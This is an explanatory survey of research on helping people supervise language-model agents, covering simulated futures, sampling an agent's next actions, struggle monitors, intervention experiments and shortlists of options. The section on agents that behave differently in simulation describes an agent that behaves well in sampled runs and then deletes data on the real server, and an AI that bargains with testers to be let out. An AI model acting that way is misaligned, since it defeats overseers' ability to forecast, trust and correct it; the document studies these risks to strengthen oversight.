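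Suh and colleagues tested Atlas with 14 researchers, who each reviewed two finished runs, one with Atlas and one with an ordinary workspace of chat and files. Both gave access to the full transcript. Participants reported understanding the agent's decisions better and having a much lower workload with Atlas. These are their own ratings, and a clear tree might make people feel they understand a run without helping them find its mistakes.

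The tree could still help people supervise an agent before a run ends. If the agent recorded its options at each choice, a screen could show the branches before the agent chose one. For the trip to Japan, the screen would show both routes, with the date of the deer park visit beside each, before the agent booked any hotels.

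## Simulating several futures of a language-model agent

He and Lim (2026), in *From Control to Foresight*, propose showing people such branches before the agent commits to one. They point out that an agent may weigh many actions while it plans, but its supervisor sees only the path it finally proposes and has to imagine the rest. In their proposal, simulation-in-the-loop, the agent stops at an important decision, simulates several possible futures, and presents each one with its main risks and benefits for the supervisor to compare.

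### Choosing between connecting flights

In He and Lim's example, an agent planning a trip to several cities wants to book a flight with a one-hour layover. The flight is available and cheaper than the alternatives, so a user who sees only an approval prompt may well accept it. With simulation-in-the-loop, the screen also shows that the short connection carries a 30% risk of delay. A later flight with a longer layover has no such risk but costs $50 more. Another option lands at a different airport, which the user might not have considered.

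The user can now decide whether avoiding a 30% risk of delay is worth $50. It is if a delay would cost them more than about $167, so someone on the way to a wedding would probably take the later flight.

The designer has to choose the simulation's level of detail as well as its depth and breadth. Running a piece of code reveals a lot but takes time. A language model can predict the outcome faster, but it may leave out something important or make something up. Showing more futures helps only if they differ in ways that matter to the user.

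*From Control to Foresight* is a perspective paper and reports no experiment, so it offers no evidence that people would decide better this way. In its example, the 30% is the chance of a delay if the user takes the flight. The screen doesn't show how likely the agent is to book each flight if left alone. That likelihood doesn't matter while the agent waits for an answer, but it matters to someone deciding whether the agent can safely continue unattended.

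Before language-model agents existed, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015; first released in 2014) proposed running a new AI design many times in a simulated world and letting its designers explore the results. Hibbard had worked on software for viewing weather simulations and imagined a similar display that would show parallel futures side by side and let people zoom in and play them forward. These futures would show what kind of world the AI would try to bring about, so that people could reject a bad design before releasing it. They did not have to be accurate predictions.

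### How to produce a range of next actions

Suppose the cleanup agent is again under instructions to avoid deleting old files and has just inspected the backup folder. A system can use five steps to estimate what the agent will do next.

The simulation first saves the agent's situation, including its instructions, its trace and the state of the server. It then has the agent choose its next action many times from this point, without carrying out any of the choices. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the choices can differ.

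Restoring a situation exactly is difficult. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does it by repeating every recorded action from the start and checking that each result matches the original byte for byte. This works because the test environment, a simulated online retailer, always responds to the same actions in the same way. It may not work on a live server, which can change from one minute to the next.

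The second step is to group choices that amount to the same action. Two deletion commands may differ only in spelling, and counting them separately would make deletion look rarer than it is. But grouping only by type of command would put deleting a cache in the same group as deleting the customer records. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared matching whole commands with matching only their type when using an agent's consistency to predict whether it would succeed at a task. Matching whole commands worked slightly better on average, with an AUROC of 0.811 instead of 0.794. The difference was largest in a text-based household game, where "go to" made up 41–60% of the steps and the destination was what mattered.

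The third step is to count how often each action occurs. In one example, Ma and colleagues ran an agent ten times on the task of putting a salt shaker on a cabinet. The agent began by looking around in five runs and went straight to a countertop in the other five.

Next, the system tries each distinct action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the server. If 300 samples contain only four distinct actions, and the server responds predictably, four trials are enough.

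Finally, the system attaches the predicted consequences to each action. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes a format for web agents that would suit this step. For each predicted outcome, the paper's system records the state before and after the action, what would cause the change, the evidence for it, and whether it is reversible. If there is too little evidence, the system marks the action as uncertain and gathers more before letting the agent proceed.

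For the backup folder, the result might look like this:

| Next action | Samples out of 300 | Estimated chance | Result in the sandbox | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the folder | 212 | 71% | Frees 18 GB and slows the server for a while | Yes |
| Ask the developer | 49 | 16% | Nothing changes until the developer answers | Yes |
| Leave it alone | 31 | 10% | The server stays nearly full | Yes |
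| Delete the folder | 8 | 3% | Frees 40 GB and removes the customer records | Only with another copy |

A single consistency score can't replace such a list. Ma and colleagues score a situation by estimating the chance that two runs would choose the same action, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. That chance is about 54% in the table, and it would still be about 54% if the eight deletions had instead been decisions to leave the folder alone. An agent can also be consistently wrong. Agents were highly consistent on some online shopping tasks that they never completed.

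### How much agents vary

The length of the list depends on the task and on how finely the system distinguishes actions. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 different tool sequences per task. The details the models gave to the tools varied more. On scales where 1 means identical, average similarity was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for details. For ambiguous requests, the similarity of details fell to 0.52.

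Most of this variation in detail was harmless, such as a differently worded search, and it did not predict failure. But a difference in detail can also do harm, for example if it changes which folder the agent deletes. Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps. This suggests that a forecast made near the start of a task would catch many of the points where the agent could take different actions. The models Yagubyan tested are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may vary less.

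### Rare actions and long paths

An action with probability p appears at least once in n samples with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the agent has a 1% chance of deleting the folder, there is only an 18% chance that a set of 20 samples will include a deletion. The system needs about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of including one.

| Chance of the action | Appears in 20 samples | Appears in 100 samples | Appears in 300 samples | Samples needed for 95% |
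|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% | 29 |
| 3% | 46% | 95% | over 99% | 99 |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

The number of samples should therefore depend on how much harm the action could do. Given the losses in the cleanup example, intervening is worthwhile if the chance of deletion exceeds 2%. To rule out a chance that high with 95% confidence, the system needs 149 samples with no deletions. Twenty samples with no deletions are still compatible with a chance of almost 14%.

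The number of possible paths multiplies with each step ahead. With three options at each step, there are 243 paths after five steps and 59,049 after ten. Even if the agent takes its most probable option 70% of the time at every step, the most likely five-step path has only about a 17% chance.

Forecast errors accumulate over successive steps, as departures from a plan do. If a forecast is right 90% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it gets five steps in a row right 59% of the time.

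These figures are less discouraging than they look, because runs that diverge often reach the same situation later. In the salt shaker task, all ten runs reached the same countertop and continued identically from there. Ma and colleagues merged identical situations, which reduced 60 actions to 11 situations and 14 different moves.

A supervisor also doesn't need to know the whole path. To estimate the chance that the customer records will disappear within five steps, the system can run the agent for five steps 300 times and count the runs in which the records disappear. If the total chance is 1%, they will probably disappear in at least one run, whether there are 243 possible paths or 59,049. But each run takes longer than sampling a single action and requires an environment that responds to what the agent does.

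### Simulating the environment with a language model

A system can copy the files on a server, but not an airline's booking system or a customer who answers emails. A language model can stand in for them by predicting how they would respond. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works in five text environments. They compared models given three examples in their instructions with a small model trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions from each environment. The table shows how often the predicted response exactly matched the real one.

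| Environment | Best model given examples | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 77% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 73% | 99% |
| Text adventure (TextWorld) | 49% | 71% |
| Online shop (WebShop) | 66% | 79% |
| Software tools (StableToolBench) | 0% | 49% |

An exact match is a strict standard, because the same situation can be described in different ways. Li and colleagues therefore also had agents complete tasks in the simulation, then repeated their actions in the real environment. In the household tasks, 59% of these repeated runs succeeded, compared with 62% when agents worked in the real environment from the start. In the online shop, the success rates were 20% and 30%, respectively.

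The simulated shop was therefore much less reliable than the simulated household. A supervisor's agent is more likely to work somewhere like the shop, with an enormous number of possible pages and search results. At 79% accuracy per step, with independent errors, a five-step simulation of the shop would be correct at every step only 31% of the time.

The models given examples date from 2025, and later ones probably predict better. Even so, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey of such simulators, reports that trained models' large advantage over prompted models is one of the field's most consistent findings. It also warns that a model that predicts single steps accurately may still be unreliable over many steps. Designers can reduce the harm from wrong predictions by using a sandbox wherever possible and labelling a language model's predictions as guesses. The developer could then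 trust a sandbox's list of the files a deletion would remove more than a language model's prediction of how a customer would react.

### Asking the agent to predict itself

Asking the agent what it is going to do would take much less computation than simulating its futures. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes tasks of this kind. In one, a model is given a dilemma and has to estimate, without first reasoning step by step, how likely it would be to choose each of two actions if it did.

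In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a broader test of how well models predict their own behaviour. They measured, across many situations, how often 12 models did things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, lie or break a company's rules. They then asked the models to predict these rates. The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and measured rates, where 1 would be perfect and 0 means the predictions are no guide to the measured rates.

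| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
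| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models predicted their own behaviour no better than they predicted that of AI agents in general. Their predictions seem to reflect roughly how AI systems behave, but little of how each model differs. When high rates of a behaviour were harmful, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a statement such as "I would not" should not reassure anyone.

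They were predicting rates of behaviour across situations, though, not the next action in a task already under way. The tests with agents gave the models only the opening situation. An agent that has just inspected the backup folder has far more information and might predict its next command better.

Agents also overestimate how well their work will turn out. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that one model, asked after it had finished, estimated its success rate at 77% when the actual rate was 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs tended to give the best estimates. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents predicted a range for their own code's score. The actual score fell inside that range only 32–61% of the time, depending on the version of the system, and when it fell outside, it was usually lower than predicted. The predictions did not improve over the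 course of a run.

Sampling seems to work somewhat better than asking the agent. Ma and colleagues' consistency score predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.769 when agents judged their own runs. But the samples have to start from the agent's real situation. When Blandfort and Pawar ran models in invented situations that resembled the real ones, the correlation with the models' actual behaviour was only 0.14. Testing the agent on a made-up server with a made-up backup folder may therefore reveal little about what it will do on the real server.

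### Agents that behave differently in simulation

Sampling relies on what the agent does instead of what it says about itself, so a false statement of its intentions can't distort the forecast. The forecast still depends on the agent behaving the same way in the samples as in reality. If the agent could tell the two apart, it might compress the folder in all 300 samples and then delete it on the real server.

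Hibbard considered an AI that discovers it is in a simulation and offers to serve its testers in the real world if they help it reach its goals. One of Hibbard's safeguards was to define the AI's goals entirely within the simulated world, so that being let out would not serve them. This can't protect a supervisor, because the agent in the simulated futures is the same one that will work on the real server. A display could easily adopt another of Hibbard's safeguards, which was to finish the simulation before anyone looks at it. It could also omit the agent's messages and show only its actions and their effects, which would give the agent less opportunity to influence the supervisor.

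Starting from real situations removes many of the clues that an agent is being tested. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes taking recent conversations with an older model, removing the model's last reply, and having a new model write another. OpenAI counts how often the new replies go wrong, then repeats the measurement after releasing the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that when the rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time.

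These forecasts estimate rates across many conversations, not one agent's next action. They are also easier to make than forecasts for an agent that uses tools, because simulating that agent requires realistic responses from every tool. Even so, inconsistencies in how OpenAI recreated the conversations distorted its estimates more than changes in what people were using the models for.

Supervisors can check the sampled probabilities against what the agent actually does, as forecasters check their predictions. If samples give a 1% chance of deletion for each of 1,000 decisions, about ten deletions should follow when nobody intervenes. Thirty would show that the agent behaves differently in the samples than in real use, or that the samples leave out something important. But this check can't expose an agent that misbehaves only once, in a situation that has never come up before.

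### Previews that people don't open

Even accurate futures are useless if the supervisor doesn't look at them. *Foresee* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a headset display that guides people through unfamiliar tasks. The display can show the next instruction, a picture of what a particular mistake would cause, a comparison of two methods, and a list of the steps to come.

In a pilot study, six people painted on a tablet, played a survival game and mixed a drink. They liked the idea of the previews but rarely opened them. All six said the list of steps gave them a sense of control, but none explored the later steps during a task. One did not want to "explore questions beyond the next-step guidance" until the task was done. When Sun and colleagues put the consequence of a likely mistake in plain view, the two people who used that version said they consulted it before acting.

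They then tested the finished display with 24 people, each of whom did one task with basic guidance, one with added video demonstrations, and one with videos and previews. In the painting task, people completed 47% of the steps without an error with basic guidance, 63% with videos, and 83% with videos and previews. Only the difference between 47% and 83% was statistically significant, and the videos may account for part of it. The researchers found no significant difference when they combined all three tasks.

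These participants were doing the tasks themselves and had little attention to spare. A supervisor has more time to look ahead, but may also be watching several agents or doing other work. Expecting supervisors to explore a tree of futures therefore seems unwise, which is another reason to use forecasts mainly to decide when to interrupt them.

The warning would also have to identify something the supervisor can do. One participant in Sun and colleagues' study saw a picture of a bad outcome but did not connect it with their own problem, and wanted to know which setting to change. "The agent may delete old_backup next" would meet this need better than a picture of a server without its customer records.

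### Warnings from the agent's own behaviour

A monitor can also forecast trouble without simulating anything. The monitor in *CURA* watches a computer-use agent for signs of struggle, such as phrases like "not working", unusually long output, and screens that would be surprising in a successful run. It combines these signs into a score at each step and keeps a running total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

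Here Sₜ is the score at step t and Wₜ is the total so far. Subtracting 0.5 at every step makes the effect of an occasional odd step fade. At one setting, the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches about 17, so an agent that scores 2 at every step would trigger it at the twelfth step.

The researchers chose the thresholds to keep false alarms below a fixed limit. The values of d' below follow from the published rates.

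| Limit on false alarms | Actual false alarms | Failures flagged | Median warning before the end | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 steps | 1.40 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 steps | 1.31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 steps | 1.27 |

*CURA* counts the 31 steps of warning up to the end of the run, which may come after the last moment at which intervention would have helped. If an agent deletes a folder at step 20 and carries on until step 60, an alarm at step 29 counts as 31 steps of warning even though it comes nine steps after the deletion. The failures were unfinished or incorrect tasks, which may not have caused any harm.

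The monitor works best when an agent struggles for a long time. At the 10% limit, it flagged 61% of failures in tasks that involved several applications, 22% in browser tasks, and none in tasks with documents or a media player, where agents tended to fail quickly and with few visible signs of trouble. The monitor would probably not flag an agent that confidently deletes the wrong folder. Sampling could still reveal that risk, because it doesn't depend on the agent showing difficulty.

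An alarm's usefulness depends on the response to it. When the researchers stopped every run that set off an alarm, at a threshold with about 10% false alarms, the share of tasks the agent fully solved fell from 80% to 72%, because some of those runs would have succeeded. In another test, they reran 70 failed tasks and had a stronger model step in with a correction whenever the alarm went off. It stepped in on 38 of them, and 23 of the 70 tasks then succeeded, the same number as when the stronger model planned all 70 from the start. The researchers did not test interventions at random moments, so it's unclear how much the timing of the alarms contributed.

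### Rerunning a task to see whether an intervention helped

ReplayRCA comes closest to measuring the quality of interventions directly, although its supervisors were AI models and none of them saw a forecast. The agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock for the simulated retailer. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and the pending action, but did not know whether the run would succeed. It could let the agent proceed or, once per run, replace the action with another.

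Canale and Soulis then measured the effect of the intervention. They restored the situation just before it, carried out the replacement action, and let the agent finish the task five times. They did the same with the agent's original action and subtracted the second success rate from the first. They needed this comparison because agents sometimes recover by themselves. When the researchers restarted failed runs at random points with the original action, the agents succeeded 28% of the time. Without the comparison, those successes would have been credited to the supervisor.

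Five supervisors each watched 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success. The net score is the average gain in success over all 87 runs, minus five points for each intervention.

| Supervisor | Failing runs interrupted | Gain in success on failing runs | Sound runs interrupted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
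| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

GPT-6.1 Sol interrupted every failing run and few sound ones, so its d' would have been excellent. It still came last because its interventions often didn't help. An experiment that only measured which runs a supervisor interrupts would not have shown this.

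When the same model saw the complete record of a failed run and knew that it had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, 14.5 more than when it supervised live. The other three models that did both jobs showed no significant difference, so this may be specific to one model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a supervisor who can explain a failure from a trace could also have prevented it.

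GPT-6.1 Sol also tended to intervene early, usually by making the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the pending action. Canale and Soulis point out that the agent still makes the later decision and can repeat its mistake. More lead time is therefore not always better. For example, a developer who makes the cleanup agent read the folder's contents at the start may still have to stop the deletion later.

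The five reruns that Canale and Soulis made with the agent's original action for their comparison are what a supervisor would want to see: five simulated futures in which nobody intervenes. To test whether such reruns help, researchers could show them to half of a group of human supervisors, give the other half only the trace, and score both groups by rerunning the task after each intervention. They would need different runs, because Canale and Soulis kept only those that nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded when restarted, so five reruns would reveal the answer. A fair test would include runs that could go either way, where the supervisor still has to judge whether the risk justifies intervening.

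## Giving people a short list of actions or answers

A screen can list a few options instead of showing simulated futures. A person can use such a list to choose their own next action, to tell an agent what to do, or to watch for something dangerous the agent might do. The list can look the same for all three uses, but most of the evidence comes from people choosing their own actions or answers, while supervisors mainly need to watch for danger.

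### Fighting a wildfire from a shortlist

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people choose better actions when an AI agent removes some of their options. In the study's game, a fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. Each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and fire may spread from the others to neighbouring tiles, more easily where the trees are dense. The player tries to save as many tiles as possible.

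The agent, a neural network that had practised on 150,000 simulated games, scores each burning tile by how well the game is likely to go if the player chooses it. The system rescales the scores so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then offers the best tile, along with every other tile for which

score + W ≥ 1 − ε

The number ε sets how far below the best score a tile's score can be for the tile to be listed. Each turn, the system draws a small random bonus, W, and adds it to every score except the best. Burning tiles that aren't on the list appear faded, and the player can't choose them.

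Suppose four burning tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.88 and 0, and ε is 0.1. The first two are always on the list. The third is listed only if it gets a bonus of at least 0.02, which happens about 5% of the time at the setting the researchers used. The fourth is never listed. If ε were 1, the player could choose any of the four, and if it were 0, the list would nearly always contain only the best tile. The length of the list also depends on how close the scores are. If one tile is far better than the rest, the player has no choice, but if several are almost equally good, the player chooses between them.

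To find the best ε, Straitouri and colleagues designed a bandit algorithm, a method for finding the best of many options when each trial gives only a noisy result. The random bonus makes average results change smoothly with ε, so results at one value help predict results at nearby values. The algorithm divides the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and tries the midpoint of each, 0.25 and 0.75, in four games. It drops any half whose results are too far below the best, splits each remaining interval in two, and repeats with 16 games per interval, then 64, and so on. On data from games that people had already played, the algorithm got closer to the best possible result than a method that spread the same number of trials evenly.

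In the main study, 1,600 people played ten games each, with ε set from 0 to 1. Players did best with ε between 0.08 and 0.12, which limited them to tiles that the agent rated nearly as good as its top choice. Players in this range got results 29.65% better than those of people who could choose any burning tile, and 2.31% better than the agent's. Players also beat the agent at several other values of ε. The benefit disappears at both extremes, because players with ε near 0 just carry out the agent's choices and players with ε at 1 get no help.

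For every 100 tiles that people lost to fire on their own, the agent alone would have lost about 72, and people with the best shortlist would have lost about 70. Nearly all of the improvement came from the agent's knowledge, and the rest came from people's choices. The researchers chose the best range of ε after seeing the results, so the 2.31% may be slightly too high.

In the game, a poor choice lost some trees, but no single choice was a disaster. Straitouri and colleagues say their method would have to take safety into account before anyone used it where the stakes are high.

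### When the right answer is missing

An earlier experiment shows the danger of restricting people to a list that may omit the right answer. For *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted pictures into 16 categories. A classifier shortened the list of categories for each picture. Unless the picture was very easy, people were more accurate with shorter lists, as long as the list included the right answer.

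Some people had to answer from the list, while others could also choose "Other" and name a different category. Those restricted to the list were more accurate on average, even though they were certain to be wrong whenever it left out the right answer. The classifier was right about 85% of the time and people on their own 76%, so when people rejected its list, they were often less reliable than it was. But the list can also cause someone to get an answer wrong that they would have gotten right alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) addresses this problem.

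This trade-off makes sense for sorting pictures, where one mistake matters about as much as another. It is much less suitable for supervisors, who are there for the cases the AI gets wrong. They need a way to reject everything on the list, even if they sometimes use it when they shouldn't.

### Two suggested answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested suggestions that people could reject. They assembled 1,886 questions, on topics ranging from reading comprehension and advanced science to whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and rated its confidence. For 191 questions where its confidence was low, 46 people saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, then gave their own answers.

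The researchers used some of these questions to calibrate their methods and reported results for the other 122. People answered 28.4% correctly on their own and 38.3% with the two suggestions, slightly more than the model's 37.7%. When the researchers took the majority answer for each question, the gain was smaller, from 35.2% to 38.5%. The effect of the suggestions differed between questions the model got right and those it got wrong.

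| Model's own answer | Questions | People alone | People with two suggestions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points |
| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points |
| All | 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% | 9.9 points |

About two-thirds of the overall gain came from questions the model had answered correctly. The gain on the other questions was small enough to be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the difference between the two gains is also just short of statistically significant, so it is less certain than it appears that the gains differ.

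People's use of the suggestions supports the same conclusion. They adopted one 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. If rejecting the suggestions counts as an intervention, d' is only about 0.46. When the model was wrong, people who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. Those who rejected the suggestions were right 28.9% of the time.

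Adopting more correct suggestions helps someone answering questions more than it helps a supervisor, because the agent would have taken those correct actions anyway. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, five of them harmful, and a supervisor allows 85 of the 95 sound ones and stops two of the harmful ones. With a new display, the supervisor allows all 95 sound actions but still stops two harmful ones. The supervisor's accuracy rises from 87% to 97%, and the agent interrupts its work less often, but the same three harmful actions go through.

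Xu and colleagues also found that people anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. This anchoring undermines one theoretical argument for short lists. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) proves that, under a standard model of ranking errors, a person choosing between an algorithm's top two items picks the best item more often than the algorithm does alone. But the proof assumes the person is as accurate as the algorithm and isn't anchored on its ranking.

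Suggestions worked best when they made an answer easier to check, for example by pointing people to the relevant part of a long text. In a few cases, a suggestion that an assistant was malicious led people to reconsider behaviour they would otherwise have dismissed as harmless. A warning about an agent's next action could help in the same way, but only 17 of the 122 questions were about deception.

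### Three suggestions in random order

Shuffling the list might help if people favour the first suggestion. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) showed people up to three candidate answers in shuffled order, each with a short reason, and hid the model's confidence. The 3,957 questions covered tasks such as spotting lies by AI systems and judging whether an agent's plan was safe. For each question, they took the most common answer among three people.

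Overall accuracy barely changed, at 62.5% without the candidates and 61.7% with them, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. On questions that the model got right when it answered alone, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the list. On questions that it got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, which means they corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes.

When the answer the model ranked first was wrong but another was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a set of questions about lying and 16% of the time in a set about conversations. They couldn't see the ranking, so it can't have swayed them directly. The wrong answer may have come with a more convincing reason.

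The result for agents' plans is the most relevant to supervision. People recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without the candidates and 81.2% with them, so the unsafe approval rate rose from 10.3% to 18.8%. Accuracy on safe plans improved, so people may have become more trusting without becoming worse at telling safe plans from unsafe ones.

Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change. Their results are also worse than those of Xu and colleagues, who found a small gain on questions that the model got wrong. Xu and colleagues tested suggestions only where the model was unsure, while the larger study by Shi and colleagues also included questions on which the model may have been confidently wrong. The model could give more persuasive reasons for its confident mistakes.

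### Telling an agent what to do

Lists work better when the person knows something the agent doesn't. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a web agent for blind and low-vision people that pauses when it reaches a choice the user's request doesn't settle. In a field study with an earlier agent, someone asked for the cheapest sparkling water. Several products had the same price, and the agent picked one without mentioning that others had different flavours or better ratings. Morae lists the options and waits for the user to choose. Ten blind and low-vision people completed more tasks with it than with agents that didn't pause in this way, and their choices matched their preferences better.

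A system can't easily predict which options people will want. In *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), 19 researchers used an agent that writes reports on scientific papers. For each question, the agent proposed eight possible actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and the researchers ticked the ones they wanted. In many cases, language models predicted these choices little better than chance. Their predictions improved most when they had the person's full history of past choices, but people's choices also changed with their goals.

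A list for this purpose should therefore include options that differ in ways the user may care about. But a rejected option isn't necessarily dangerous. In DRACULA, users most often rejected an action because it narrowed the report too much, was off topic, missed their goal, or added more than they needed. An agent that learned only from such choices would learn what its user likes, but might learn very little about which actions would do harm.

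### The same four actions for each purpose

The backup folder example shows how much the best list depends on its purpose. Suppose again that the agent will probably compress the folder but may ask the developer, leave the folder alone or delete it. Deletion has a 3% chance and would cause a loss of 100.

| What the developer is doing | Best list | Effect of leaving out "delete" |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up the server personally, with AI advice | Compress; ask a colleague | Prevents a disastrous choice |
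| Telling the agent what to do | Compress; leave alone; delete, with a warning | Removes an option the developer may have good reason to want |
| Watching what the agent might do | Delete; compress; leave alone; ask; something else | Hides the reason to intervene |

A developer doing the cleanup personally is safer without the option to delete. If they would choose it by mistake 5% of the time, those mistakes alone would cause an average loss of 5. Taking deletion off the list, as the wildfire system did with poor choices, removes that loss.

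A developer who is telling the agent what to do may know that another copy of the records exists, in which case deletion could be the best option. The list should include deletion, with a clear warning. It doesn't need "ask the developer", because the agent is already asking.

Deletion is the most important entry for a developer watching the agent. Without it, the list contains three fairly harmless actions with an average loss of about 0.74 on the earlier figures, so stopping the agent, which has a loss of 2, seems wasteful. The true average loss, counting the possible deletion, is 3.72. The developer should therefore intervene, but the shorter list leaves out the action that justifies stopping.

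*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) gives some indirect support for this concern. Clinicians assessed patients without AI, with all of an AI's predictions, or with some potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding predictions reduced the damage from overreliance overall, but it increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss something that is there. The support is indirect because clinicians saw no prediction in the withheld cases, rather than an incomplete list.

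Leaving deletion off the list would protect the server if the system also blocked the agent from taking any unlisted action. The list would then restrict the agent's actions rather than forecast them. But the restriction works only if whatever builds the list detects the danger. If the agent has missed the customer records and rates deletion as its best option, the wildfire method will list deletion, and with a small enough ε, deletion may be the only option listed.

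The screen should also make clear what clicking an entry does. When a developer is telling the agent what to do, clicking "delete" carries out the deletion, but when they are watching for danger, they might expect the same click to block it.
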